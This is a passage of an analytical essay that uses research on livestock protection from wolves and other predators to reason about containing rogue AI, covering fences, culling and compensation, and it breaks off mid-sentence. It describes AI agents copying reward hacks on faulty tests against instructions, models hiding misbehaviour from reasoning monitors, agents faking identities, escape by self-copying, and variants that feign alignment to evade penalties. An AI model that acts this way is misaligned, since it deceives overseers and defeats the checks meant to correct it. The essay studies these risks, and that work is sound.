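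Deterrents such as lights and noises prevented all damage for three to five months at best, and their effect dropped quickly over longer periods. Guardian llamas kept ewes safe from dogs, foxes and coyotes for about five months, and their effectiveness dropped sharply after about 14 months. For lambs, the decline began after two months. The flagged line with a relative risk of 0 in Eklund's review kept wolves out for 60 days before they crossed it and killed livestock.

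Measures that physically block the predator lasted longer. Electric fences prevented all damage in five of seven cases, for periods of three months to three years, and night corrals kept hyenas from cattle for two years. These cases come from studies with weaker designs than Eklund and colleagues would accept, and some of the periods ended only because the researchers stopped observing. Fences also need upkeep, and Khorozyan and Waltert note that predators get through when the voltage is low or the wire is broken.

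Calving control, in which ranchers shorten the season when cows give birth, worked as well as any fence. Newborn calves are in the fields for less time, so the method gives predators fewer easy targets rather than frightening them or shutting them out. In one study, it stopped losses to pumas, wolves, black bears and coyotes for all three years of monitoring.

Owners can slow habituation by saving a deterrent for the weeks of greatest danger, rotating deterrents, or combining a visual signal with a real penalty, as electrified fladry does. Treves and colleagues suggest that random or moving signals may also help. These methods all keep the animal uncertain for longer, but they assume that it cannot work out what is behind the signal.

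### Whether protection moves the losses next door

A wolf that cannot get into one corral may walk on to the next. Suppose that 100 herds each lose 5 sheep a year and that half the owners build fences. If the wolves simply turn to the other half, the fenced herds might lose 2 sheep each and the unfenced ones 8. The total is then

50 × 2 + 50 × 8 = 500,

exactly what it was before. Yet the relative risk is 2/8 = 0.25, so a study that compared the two groups would report an excellent fence. The more the losses move, the better the fence appears.

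Few studies have checked whether protecting some animals moves the risk to their neighbours. In Tanzania, the fortified and traditional enclosures were on average only 233 metres apart, a short distance for a hyena. Franchini and colleagues kept their lit and unlit groups about 10 kilometres apart but did not test whether risk moved to the neighbours, and they say they cannot rule it out. *Effectiveness of a LED flashlight technique in reducing livestock depredation by lions* hypothesises that lions around Nairobi National Park might go farther from the park to find enclosures without lights. In one study in Eklund's review, a sheep herd was in two bands, and every loss occurred in the band without a guard dog.

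In the most direct test, *Low-stress livestock handling protects cattle in a five-predator habitat*, Louchouarn and Treves (2023) studied eight herds in Alberta under an experienced ranch manager who saw each one about every nine days. Two newly trained riders also visited half the herds every one to three days, and the two groups swapped halfway through the season. Bears, wolves, cougars and coyotes did not shift towards the herds with fewer visits. This is only mildly reassuring, since every herd had some supervision and predators killed or injured no cattle under either arrangement.

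The risk that protecting some targets will shift losses to others is probably greater with AI systems than with wolves, because software can probe thousands of networks for the weakest, while a wolf has to walk to the next farm. If large banks harden their systems and small hospitals can't afford to, the banks' published losses will fall, but nobody will know whether the country is safer unless someone also counts the hospitals' losses.

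### Separate zones or shared land

Governments can also keep people and carnivores apart on a larger scale, by fencing reserves or zoning land. Krafte Holland and colleagues found 22 articles that recommended land management or zoning for big cats, but the only article that evaluated it did not recommend it.

The Tanzanian study suggests that a boundary gives little protection if the things that attract the dangerous party cross it every year. Wildebeest and zebra leave the national parks in the wet season to graze on land that people also use, and hyenas may well follow them. The odds of a hyena raid attempt were three times as high in the wet season as in the dry season.

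Europe is too crowded to have put all its wolves in reserves, and has taken a different course. In 2014, Guillaume Chapron and colleagues reported in *Science* on the recovery of carnivores in Europe's human-dominated landscapes. Kissui and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that people and carnivores can share land under the right incentives, laws and practices. The recovery shows that the animals can persist alongside people, but it doesn't show how many sheep they kill, which is the more relevant figure for AI.

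Sharing land also takes continuous work. Van Eeden and colleagues report that in Sweden, trained observers who confirm an attack on livestock immediately put up flagged lines and portable electric fences to stop the predator from coming back. A short-lived deterrent is sensible here because the danger of a repeat attack may pass before the predator gets used to it.

People and AI systems already share the same networks, so AI policy starts closer to Europe's position than to that of a fenced reserve. Strict separation is realistic for a few critical systems, and the rest of the economy would have to rely on measures that work in shared space.

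### Hardening and fast recovery

Hardening means making a possible target harder to damage and quicker to restore. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes RAND's case for it. Jackson begins with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave little time to correct an error. Companies are now adding unpredictable, fast-acting AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging incidents to become routine.

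He concludes that countries should aim for the largest net benefit from AI. In his illustration, one country gets advanced AI first, and a rival gets it later but has 5 percent lower costs. If costs and benefits are nearly equal, that difference lets the rival overtake the first country in the long run. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, in their case partly to deter conflict between states.

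Many of Jackson's measures limit how far an incident can spread. A company can restrict which systems an agent may enter and cap how many orders it can place per hour, so that a mistake produces a few surplus parts instead of thousands. Data-centre operators could develop ways to stop one customer's AI system without shutting down the whole building, which is difficult today because so many systems share the building.

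Other measures speed up recovery. Jackson wants power, water and communications companies to keep manual or older methods that work without AI, and emergency services to have other ways of communicating. For an individual, a fallback can be a second bank account that an AI assistant cannot access.

Fallbacks help keep harm bounded even after every barrier has failed. Suppose a regional power failure costs $50 million a day. If engineers need 20 days to rebuild the control software, the loss is $1 billion. If they can run the grid by hand after two days, the loss is about $100 million, however the attacker got in. The research on carnivores has no real counterpart to this, because sheep killed by predators can't be restored.

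Most of these measures also work when no one knows who caused an incident. That is a considerable advantage, because the officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had a lot of trouble with attribution.

However, a company that keeps a manual system alongside its automated one has to pay for both, and for staff who practise using the manual one. Jackson also expects a weakest-link problem, in which firms hesitate to protect themselves because trouble could still reach them through a careless supplier. And Perrow warned that an extra alarm or safety device may create interactions that nobody foresaw.

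### Separating networks and agents

Separation keeps people and the dangerous party in different spaces or networks. In network segmentation, engineers divide a network into parts with few, closely watched connections, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. The strictest version is an air gap, with no connection to outside networks.

Such barriers can fail unnoticed, as in the Anthropic test where models had internet access by mistake. Similarly, an electric fence without current looks the same as a working one until somebody tests the wire.

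Jackson also wants operators to be able to tell AI agents from other users. Companies would log each agent's actions under its identity, as they do for employees, and infrastructure operators could block agent traffic whenever it threatened the service. This should work well for malfunctioning agents that are correctly identified. A rogue agent might pose as a person or use another agent's identity, and at least one agent had already faked identities by August 2026. To block such an agent, operators would have to refuse everyone who could not prove who they were, including many legitimate users.

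A closed agent economy would apply separation to commerce. AI agents would trade with one another in a separate market, perhaps in a currency that could not be freely exchanged for dollars, and people would control the few points where goods or money could leave. A crash or fraud among the agents would then do less damage outside. There is no field evidence on how well this would work. The agents' work is valuable only if it reaches the human economy, so their owners would press for more exits, and harm could spread through those exits along with the goods. The agents could also find unintended channels, like the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

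### Whether hardening could stop a takeover

Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, such as human extinction, and focuses on incidents short of a national catastrophe. His argument therefore supports hardening against moderate harm, but it does not show that hardening would stop an AI system that set out to take control.

Two other RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, are more ambitious. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they hypothesize that people could build dependable safeguards even against a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. These safeguards would be based on limits that no amount of intelligence removes, such as those of computation, information theory and physics.

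Their example is a secret message between two people. As the imagined AI gains abilities, the people move their keys offline, shield their equipment and change their encryption. Their last resort is the one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Suppose the message is the digit 2 and the key is 3. The sender adds them and transmits the last digit of the sum, which is 5. An eavesdropper who sees the 5 cannot tell whether the message was 2 with a key of 3, or 9 with a key of 6, which add up to 15. Every message is equally possible, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which one was sent.

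Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each safeguard to make an attack take more time and resources and to raise the chance that defenders notice it, though they do not promise invulnerability. Because an AI might persuade or trick the people who control access, they suggest requiring several people to approve a sensitive action. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of fooling each of three people independently, its chance of fooling all three would be 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But if all three relied on the same forged document, their judgements would not be independent, and the chance could be close to 10 percent.

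Hardening systems against a takeover would probably be very difficult. An attacker can get around a perfect cipher by reading the message on the recipient's screen. Air gaps have failed against human opponents, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Testing and rebuilding important systems takes years, and AI may improve faster than that. An AI might also invent a kind of attack that no defender had considered.

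The number of targets is an even greater obstacle. Weapons, laboratories, power stations, water supplies and vehicles could all serve an attacker, who may need only one of them. If a country had 1,000 such sites and each had a 99.9 percent chance of holding out, the chance that all of them held would be

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent,

assuming that they failed independently. For 10 sites, the same calculation gives 99 percent. The strictest and most expensive separation therefore makes most sense for a short list of systems whose misuse could kill very large numbers of people, and shortening that list may do more good than adding another lock to every site on it.

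### Which results depend on a slow learner

Lights, flagged lines and guardian animals deter a predator while it is unsure what they can do to it. The 60 days for the flagged line and the five months for the llamas partly reflect how fast wild canids learn. A wolf has to learn, on its own or perhaps from its companions, that the strips of cloth are harmless. One copy of an AI system could share the same discovery with all the others within seconds, or practise on a replica of the barrier before approaching the real one. It is safest to assume that any protection relying on bluff or surprise would work at most once.

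Barns and electric fences rely more on the limits of an animal's body than on its ignorance. A hyena may know there are goats behind the wall and still be unable to reach them. These results apply to AI only where the attacker's abilities cannot grow enough to overcome the barrier. A missing cable or a valve that opens only by hand meets that condition much better than a password or a software filter, because an AI that became better at breaking into computers would still have to get a person or a machine to turn the valve.

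Calving control works even if the predator is strong and knows about it, because there is no calf there to attack. The equivalent for AI is to leave machinery offline or to delete data that nobody needs. This is probably the lesson that carries over best to AI. It is also the easiest protection to undo, because every new connection benefits someone immediately, and a company that trusts its other defences has less reason to forgo that benefit.

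Guarding depends on people responding in time. A herder who hears the dogs has some minutes to act, but an AI system could finish an attack before anyone reads the alert. Limits on how fast an agent may place orders, move money or change settings can give people time to respond, provided that the attacker cannot evade the limits by spreading its actions over thousands of accounts.

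## Removing or penalising the worst offenders

Livestock owners and governments have traditionally killed or relocated predators that keep coming back despite barriers. People facing a rogue AI might likewise delete or penalise the copies that had caused harm. Selective removal, which targets only the animals or copies responsible, requires much less than removing them all. It works only if people can identify the offenders, and if the survivors do not cause the harm that the offenders would have caused.

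### What killing wolves did to livestock losses

The evidence on killing predators is even weaker than the evidence on fences and dogs. *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock may protect one farm* (Santiago-Avila, Cornman and Treves, 2018) summarises a 2016 review, by the ecologist Adrian Treves and co-authors, of tests of both approaches. Most tests of killing showed no effect or higher livestock losses afterwards, and many were too flawed to support a reliable conclusion. No test of killing met the gold standard, but one test of guard dogs and one of flagged lines did.

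In the best-known study, Robert Wielgus and Kaylie Peebles reported in 2014 that the chance of attacks on livestock in the northern Rocky Mountains rose with each additional wolf killed. According to National Geographic (2014), the trend reversed only when people killed more than a quarter of a state's wolves in a single year.

Critics objected that the analysis did not properly account for changes over time. Between 1987 and 2012 wolves multiplied and spread, so they met more livestock, and the authorities also allowed more killing. Wolf deaths and livestock losses would have risen together even if neither affected the other. When another team corrected for the time trend, the same data showed more attacks on cattle in the year of the killing but fewer in the year after. That team did not consider the wolves' geographic spread, so its result is not conclusive either. Grente, Opitz and colleagues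 (2025), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of attacks around deaths of wolves*, count three studies that reached different conclusions from this dataset.

The newest large American study, *Elusive effects of legalized wolf hunting on human-wolf interactions* (Merz, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues, 2025), looks at public hunting. It compared counties in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington from 2005 to 2021. Only Idaho and Montana legalised wolf hunting during that time (outside tribal lands), and the number of wolves killed varied widely between counties and years. Each additional wolf killed by hunters was associated with about 1.8 percent fewer livestock losses in the same year.

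An average county lost only three animals a year to wolves, so each dead wolf saved about 0.05 of an animal. Hunters would have to kill about 23 wolves in such a county to save one:

3 × (1 − 0.982^23) ≈ 1.

Even this small effect is uncertain. One of the three statistical methods showed no effect, and the result from another was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used only the years from 2012, when wolf numbers were roughly stable. They also lacked reliable wolf counts for each county. Where there are more wolves, hunters probably kill more of them and farmers probably lose more livestock, which would hide part of the benefit. In one simulation that allowed for this, the effect grew to about 2.9 percent per wolf, which is still modest.

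Merz and colleagues also looked at whether hunting reduced government agents' work, since killing a single wolf in Idaho costs the agencies $9,617 on average by one estimate. They found no such saving with any of their methods. Public hunting does not concentrate on the packs that attack cattle, as Michigan Public's *New study raises questions about effectiveness of wolf hunting* (2025) pointed out, and it takes place months after wolves typically attack grazing animals.

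Results from other countries are no more consistent. *Removing wolves did not reliably prevent domestic animal losses* (Treves, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies from Slovenia, Michigan, Slovakia, Latvia and the Golan Heights. In each of the five, losses fell after some wolf killings and rose after others, and the most common result was no change. In Slovenia, losses fell in more than half of the year-to-year comparisons, but the rises were larger, for a net increase of 39 attacks. The abstract concludes that killing wolves raised losses more often than it lowered them, which is hard to reconcile with the counts for Slovenia and Latvia, where falls outnumbered rises. The paper's milder conclusion, that the effect is highly unpredictable, is better supported.

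Krafte Holland and colleagues reviewed five articles that evaluated hunting big cats, one of which recommended it (a success ratio of 0.20), and seven that evaluated relocating them, one of which recommended it (0.14). As with guard dogs, a low score does not prove that the method fails. Relocation may still fail, though, because a leopard that has learned to kill goats will probably find goats in its new district too. Banning an AI agent from one company's servers has the same weakness if another company is willing to host it.

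### Losses on neighbouring farms

Killing a predator can help one farm and harm a neighbouring one. Santiago-Avila and colleagues examined 230 verified wolf attacks on farm animals in Michigan's Upper Peninsula between 1998 and 2014. After 32 of them, government agents trapped and shot wolves nearby. After the other 198, they killed no wolves and gave the owners advice or sometimes deterrents. The researchers measured how long wolves took to attack again, at the same site and in the surrounding area.

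The comparison is fairer than most because the federal government granted and withdrew permission to kill wolves several times, for reasons unrelated to events on the farms. But the agents still chose where to trap while they had permission. The risk of another attack that year was 27 percent lower where they had killed wolves, but 22 percent higher on land up to 5.42 kilometres away. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. The 2026 review, which also draws on a second analysis of these data, reports a 78 percent rise for an area of the same size, so even the approximate size of the effect is uncertain.

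If the shift is real, a likely cause is that agents usually killed only part of a pack. The survivors may scatter beyond their old territory. Losing a breeding animal can also break up a pack or lead several females to have pups, though Grente and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much these disruptions add to livestock losses.

Santiago-Avila and colleagues suggest that the pattern could mislead farmers. Those whose losses fell would praise the trapping, while their neighbours would see a growing wolf problem and ask for more trapping, without suspecting that the first round had driven the wolves to their farms. An agency that judged the programme by demand for trapping would conclude that it was succeeding.

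### When targeting known offenders works better

Suppose that 100 wolves kill 100 sheep a year and that 10 of the wolves are responsible for 80 of the deaths. Shooting 10 wolves at random saves about 10 sheep. Shooting the 10 worst offenders saves 80. If the shooters are right half the time, they remove five offenders, who kill eight sheep each, and five of the other 90 wolves, who kill 20 between them:

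5 × 8 + 5 × (20/90) ≈ 41 sheep.

These invented figures assume that the surviving wolves behave as before and that no new wolves replace the dead ones. They show why which wolves are killed can matter more than how many. If all wolves were equally likely to attack, targeting particular wolves would have no extra benefit, and only a lower wolf population would help.

Field studies of targeted killing are more encouraging than studies of general hunting. Grente and colleagues reviewed seven studies of wolves, dingoes and coyotes that compared places or periods with and without killing. In five, attacks became significantly less likely to recur. In one of these five, which covered government killing in the northern Rockies from 1989 to 2008, the reduction was large after agents killed an entire pack and smaller after they killed part of one. That study covered only the pack's territory, so it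 would have missed any losses that shifted to neighbouring areas.

Grente and colleagues studied 362 wolves shot legally in south-eastern France between 2011 and 2020. They compared attacks on sheep within 10 kilometres during the 90 days before and after each death, adjusted for the number of sheep grazing there, and made the same comparison at places where nobody had shot a wolf. Most often, attacks fell moderately after the death of a single wolf. They fell much more after two or three deaths close together, and the reduction was greatest near where the wolves were shot.

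French rules may explain part of this success. Owners can get permission to shoot only if attacks continue despite measures such as dogs, fences and shepherds. Three quarters of the wolves were shot under permits for defending flocks, and a wolf shot while attacking sheep is very likely an offender. The shooting also happens immediately, whereas a hunter in autumn cannot know which wolf killed a calf in June.

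This does not fully reconcile the two bodies of work. Trapping in Michigan was also local and prompt but had no clear benefit, perhaps because 32 cases are too few to show one. Treves and colleagues also excluded several studies whose data were not shared or that they considered badly biased. Still, the findings are consistent with a cautious rule that removing known offenders can temporarily reduce nearby losses, but killing predators in general does little unless people kill a great many.

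Agencies may resort to removal when deterrence fails, as they did with a wolf pack in California. State biologists and wardens spent 18,000 staff hours over 114 days trying to drive the wolves away from cattle, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, but the attacks increased. By October 2025 the pack had injured or killed 92 cows and calves, and the state killed four of its members. The pack as a whole was by then known to attack cattle, so the state didn't need to identify which wolf had made each kill.

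### Misaligned variants that keep more for themselves

Developers and users retrain and modify AI systems, producing variants that behave differently. Some variants spread faster than others, so a penalty affects both the system that receives it and which variants make up the population later.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a paper mainly about bargaining between people and AI, calculates how strong a sanction has to be. A sanction here is any loss imposed on a variant because of how it behaved, whether monitors seize its resources, its developer retires it or its customers leave. The model assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves some share of its resources to people. A misaligned one leaves nothing, but monitors detect it with a certain probability and then remove a fraction of what it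 has. Misaligned variants spread if

detection probability × fraction removed < share that aligned variants leave to people.

Suppose aligned variants leave 0.2 of their resources and keep 0.8, while misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors detect half of the misaligned variants and remove 0.8 of their resources, the expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Misaligned variants then keep 0.6 on average, less than the aligned ones, and die out. If detection drops to 0.2, the expected sanction is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Misaligned variants now keep 0.84 on average and gain about 5 percent on the aligned ones in each round of growth. Starting from 1 percent of the population, they would reach half of it in about 94 rounds.

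The result changes if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nobody, so detection falls as misaligned variants spread. In the first case above, the tipping point is

1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5,

or half the population. Below it, misaligned variants still die out. If something pushes them to 60 percent, only the remaining 40 percent of monitors do their job, detection falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and misaligned variants take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

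The condition is simple enough to be useful, but it leaves out mistakes. No monitor in the model ever punishes an aligned variant. Suppose that monitors wrongly punished aligned variants 35 percent of the time, again removing 0.8 of what they had. Aligned variants would then keep

0.8 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.8) = 0.576,

which is less than the 0.6 that misaligned ones keep when monitors catch half of them. The aligned variants would lose even though the sanction on offenders was twice the required size.

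A more basic difficulty is that people may be unable to take much away from a rogue AI. If they could remove only 15 percent of a variant's resources, the expected sanction would be 0.15 even if they caught every offender, which is still below 0.2. Mohseni also expects detection to get worse as AI systems become more capable, since a capable system that expects people to halt it has a reason to hide what it can do.

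### Withholding repairs after a shared failure

People can also penalise an AI system by declining to help it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this possibility for lineages, which are groups of AI systems with the same origin and policy, such as a model family. A fault in the shared software, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown can bring down a whole lineage at once. Its recovery then depends partly on people, who may choose to restore the systems that have been useful to them.

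In each training and deployment cycle, a system in the model either uses part of its resources on a service to people (Lo and Zhao call this aligned) or uses everything to make more copies. Serving people slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But because a lineage's size multiplies from cycle to cycle, one near-total loss can wipe out the gains of many good cycles. Some aligned activity can therefore increase a lineage's long-run growth, provided that it brings repairs when the shared failure comes. The systems don't need to plan ahead or care about people for this to happen.

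If people give no rewards in normal times, the fastest-growing lineage has this share of aligned activity:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1).

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of resources used to serve people. The targeting accuracy, s, is the chance that people restore an aligned system, and they restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s. The lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it, is h. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the repairs that people give to the wrong systems, and the third subtracts those the lineage can make on its own.

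Take a 2 percent chance of failure and a cost of 10 percent. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the share is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, so even under ideal conditions only a fifth of the lineage's activity benefits people. Two thresholds then limit how far conditions can get worse:

- If the lineage cannot restore itself at all, people must target correctly more than about 85.5 percent of the time. Below that, selection favours no aligned activity.
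- If people target perfectly, the lineage's own capacity must stay below about 20 percent of theirs. Above that, their repairs no longer make aligned activity worthwhile.

The thresholds also affect each other. At 95 percent accuracy, the limit on self-restoration falls from about 20 percent to about 13 percent.

Self-restoration is the greater worry for a coexistence regime. An escaped AI that can copy itself from one hijacked machine to another can already recover to some extent without human help, and even a little of this ability may be enough for people to lose this form of influence. Growth in the AI population also weakens that influence if human repair capacity is fixed, because each system's share of repair shrinks. People may also stop targeting their help, since checking how a system behaves takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

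Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of these quantities. The model is more useful for showing that an AI lineage might depend heavily on people and still have no incentive to serve them, if people repaired good and bad systems alike.

### Why severe penalties can favour pretence

Lo and Zhao show how making up for weak detection with harsher punishment can backfire. They compare four types of AI system under a penalty that cuts the growth of any system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. A self-directed system serves itself and risks the penalty. A compliant one serves people. A third type serves itself but spends resources on appearing aligned, and a fourth spends resources on spreading outside the channels that people control.

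In their example, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretence by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the self-directed and compliant systems, while systems that pretend or escape always avoid the penalty. The table gives each type's growth as a rounded percentage of an unpenalised self-directed system's growth.

| Type of system | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
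|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89% | 87% | 82% |
| Pretending | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Escaping | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A lighter penalty leaves self-direction advantageous, while a heavier one harms the compliant systems that evaluators misjudge and does not affect the pretenders, which have spent resources to avoid it.

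The evaluators' error rate determines whether any penalty can work. In Lo and Zhao's formulas, cutting errors from 10 to 5 percent removes the upper limit on how severe the penalty can be. If errors rise to 30 percent, no penalty works, because any penalty strong enough to discourage self-direction also makes pretence more profitable than compliance. Even perfect evaluation of compliant systems would not help if pretending were less burdensome than complying.

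Experiments have already produced behaviour much like that of the pretending type. When researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to conceal it and keep misbehaving. This supports the mechanism, but it does not show how much a system outside human control would lose by pretending.

Penalties also have to continue. If people stop imposing them and repair or reward all systems alike, the systems held back by serving people fall behind again. If serving people shrinks fully aligned systems by 5 percent relative to self-directed ones in each AI generation, and one human generation spans 50 AI generations, their relative size would fall to 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, of its starting value in one human generation.

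### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Both of these models treat behaviour as a fixed property of a variant. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that the same AI model can behave very differently depending on what other agents have done. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

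Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

Catching a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34 percent) cheated too. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate had been penalised, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent.

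That last result is the closest the experiments come to testing a deterrent, but it is weak evidence about real penalties, because the punishment was a sentence in a file and the agents who read it stood to lose nothing themselves. It does show that agents can learn of a penalty and still follow the offender's example, since a rejected cheat still shows them a method that passes the test.

Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, a message from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. After the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

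Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The proportion of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

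The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so this result does not reliably rank developers. All the tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could pass, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is unknown how often such chains start in ordinary work.

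### How accurately people can pick out the offender

The usual mistake with wolves is to kill the wrong one. After an attack, Michigan's agents set traps on or near the farm for days or weeks and shot wolves they caught, which may not have included the one that killed the calf. This wastes effort, may break up a pack and leaves the offender at large, but it doesn't teach other wolves to look harmless. They may learn to avoid people, as farmers want, and a wolf that stays away from sheep in order to survive is as good for the farmer as one that doesn't want to eat them.

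Mistakes with AI systems can do more damage than mistakes with wolves, because an AI system may be able to change how it appears without changing what it does. In Lo and Zhao's example, each wrongful punishment makes pretending to behave well more attractive relative to actually doing so. A regulator who would accept shooting some innocent wolves to get the guilty one should be much less willing to accept the same error rate with AI.

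Unlike wildlife, software can leave complete records. Vaid's automatic detector was correct for 78 percent of the submissions it flagged in the first experiment and, after a revision, for more than 99 percent in the next six. Conditions were nearly ideal because the researchers had the full code and knew in advance which test was wrong. Investigators of a real incident would have neither advantage if the system had run on someone else's machines, and they might not know which system to examine.

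They would also have to decide what counts as one offender. Killing a wolf that is bolder than its packmates removes its boldness from the pack. Most of Vaid's agents were identical copies, and which of them cheated depended largely on what they had read. Replacing the cheaters with fresh copies would change little if the new copies read the same record. They would then have to remove the cheat as well as the agent, and Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread. If the fault is in the weights, every copy of that model is a potential offender, and removing a few would leave the same fault in the rest.

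Even if people could identify every offender, they could do so only after it had caused harm. A farmer can wait for a wolf's first attack before calling in the shooters, because that attack kills only a few sheep, but an AI system's first serious offence might be its worst. Sanctions can limit the usual yearly loss from systems that offend early and on a small scale, but a system that behaved well until it could do great damage would give people no earlier reason to act.

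## Compensation and payments for living with risk

Barriers and penalties do not prevent every loss. A payment can shift the burden of the remaining losses from a herder to taxpayers or tourists. It may also change how well the herder guards the sheep, or whether the herder poisons wolves, but it does not directly affect the wolf. People might one day pay an AI system directly, but that would be trade rather than compensation.

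Conservation programmes pay people in four main ways. Compensation reimburses owners after a predator kills their animals. Insurance does the same for owners who have paid a premium beforehand. Payment for preventive work covers fences, dogs or a herder's time. Payment for results rewards a measured outcome, such as the number of young predators born on a community's land, whether or not anyone there lost livestock.

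The choice affects how much care owners take. Suppose that wolves kill ten of a farmer's sheep each year, worth $200 each, and that a guard dog costing $1,000 a year would cut the loss to two. The dog saves the farmer 8 × $200 = $1,600, which is more than it costs. If the government refunds 80 percent of every loss, the farmer bears only $40 per sheep, and the dog saves him only 8 × $40 = $320. He therefore goes without the dog, and eight more sheep die each year, which is an example of moral hazard.

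An insurer covering the same 80 percent could restore the incentive. The dog would save the insurer 8 × $160 = $1,280 in claims, so the insurer could take $700 off the premium of any farmer who kept one, and the dog would pay for itself again. A flat yearly payment for having wolves nearby avoids the problem, because the farmer receives it whatever happens to the sheep and still bears the full cost of each one that dies.

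### What compensation achieved in Wisconsin, Italy and Kenya

In the big-cat review by Krafte Holland and colleagues, 9 of the 14 articles that evaluated compensation recommended it. That success ratio of 0.64 is the highest for any broad type of measure, but the individual studies disagree, partly because they measured different things.

To measure tolerance of wolves, Lisa Naughton-Treves and two co-authors asked 535 rural Wisconsin residents how many wolves the state should have and whether they would shoot one. In their study, published in 2003, livestock producers and bear hunters who had received compensation were no more tolerant than those who reported losing animals but had received nothing. A person's social group predicted tolerance better than compensation did. All groups still approved of the payments, so a compensation scheme can be popular without making people more tolerant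 of wolves.

Boitani, Ciucci and Raganella-Pelliccioni (2010), in *Ex-post compensation payments for wolf predation on livestock in Italy*, compiled national records for 1991 to 1995. Payments averaged about €1.8 million a year, or roughly €5,150 per wolf, and covered 86 percent of the losses farmers claimed. Costs varied widely between regions, mostly because of different rules and procedures rather than different numbers of wolves. Conflict and illegal killing persisted, and the researchers found no evidence that the payments worked as a conservation tool. They also point out that nobody had monitored the schemes in 35 years, so the payments might have had benefits that no one recorded.

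Results from Kenya look much better, because researchers counted the lions killed. Using eight years of records from four adjoining areas of Maasailand, Leela Hazzah and co-authors (2014) estimated that compensation reduced lion killing by 87 to 91 percent. Lion Guardians, a programme that employs local people to track lions and help herders avoid them, reduced it by 99 percent, with or without compensation. The programmes were not randomly assigned to areas, so the difference between their effects is less certain than the large drop in killing under both.

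The results of a compensation scheme on Kuku Group Ranch, in the same part of Kenya, look different depending on the measure. People speared or poisoned significantly fewer lions after payments began in 2008. But livestock losses, the more relevant measure for AI, did not change significantly from year to year between 2008 and 2013. Herds and wildlife both grew over part of that period, so the rate of loss may have fallen, but the records are not enough to tell.

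### Sweden's payments for wolverines

Wolverines in northern Sweden live largely on semi-domestic reindeer, which Indigenous Sámi herders graze over areas too large to fence. In 1996 Sweden stopped compensating herders for dead reindeer and began paying their communities for each documented female wolverine with cubs. The payment has been 200,000 kronor since 2002, however many reindeer the wolverines kill.

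Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, tested whether the payments protected female wolverines. They followed 95 adults with radio transmitters between 1996 and 2011. Poachers killed about 8 percent of the females and 21 percent of the males each year. Norwegian hunters and trappers, working in the same population, killed the two sexes about equally, so the difference is not simply that females are harder to kill. Documented reproductions in Sweden rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012.

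In their population model, wolverine numbers grow by 6 percent a year at the observed poaching rates. If poachers killed females as often as males, numbers would shrink by 3 percent a year. Over a decade, that is the difference between

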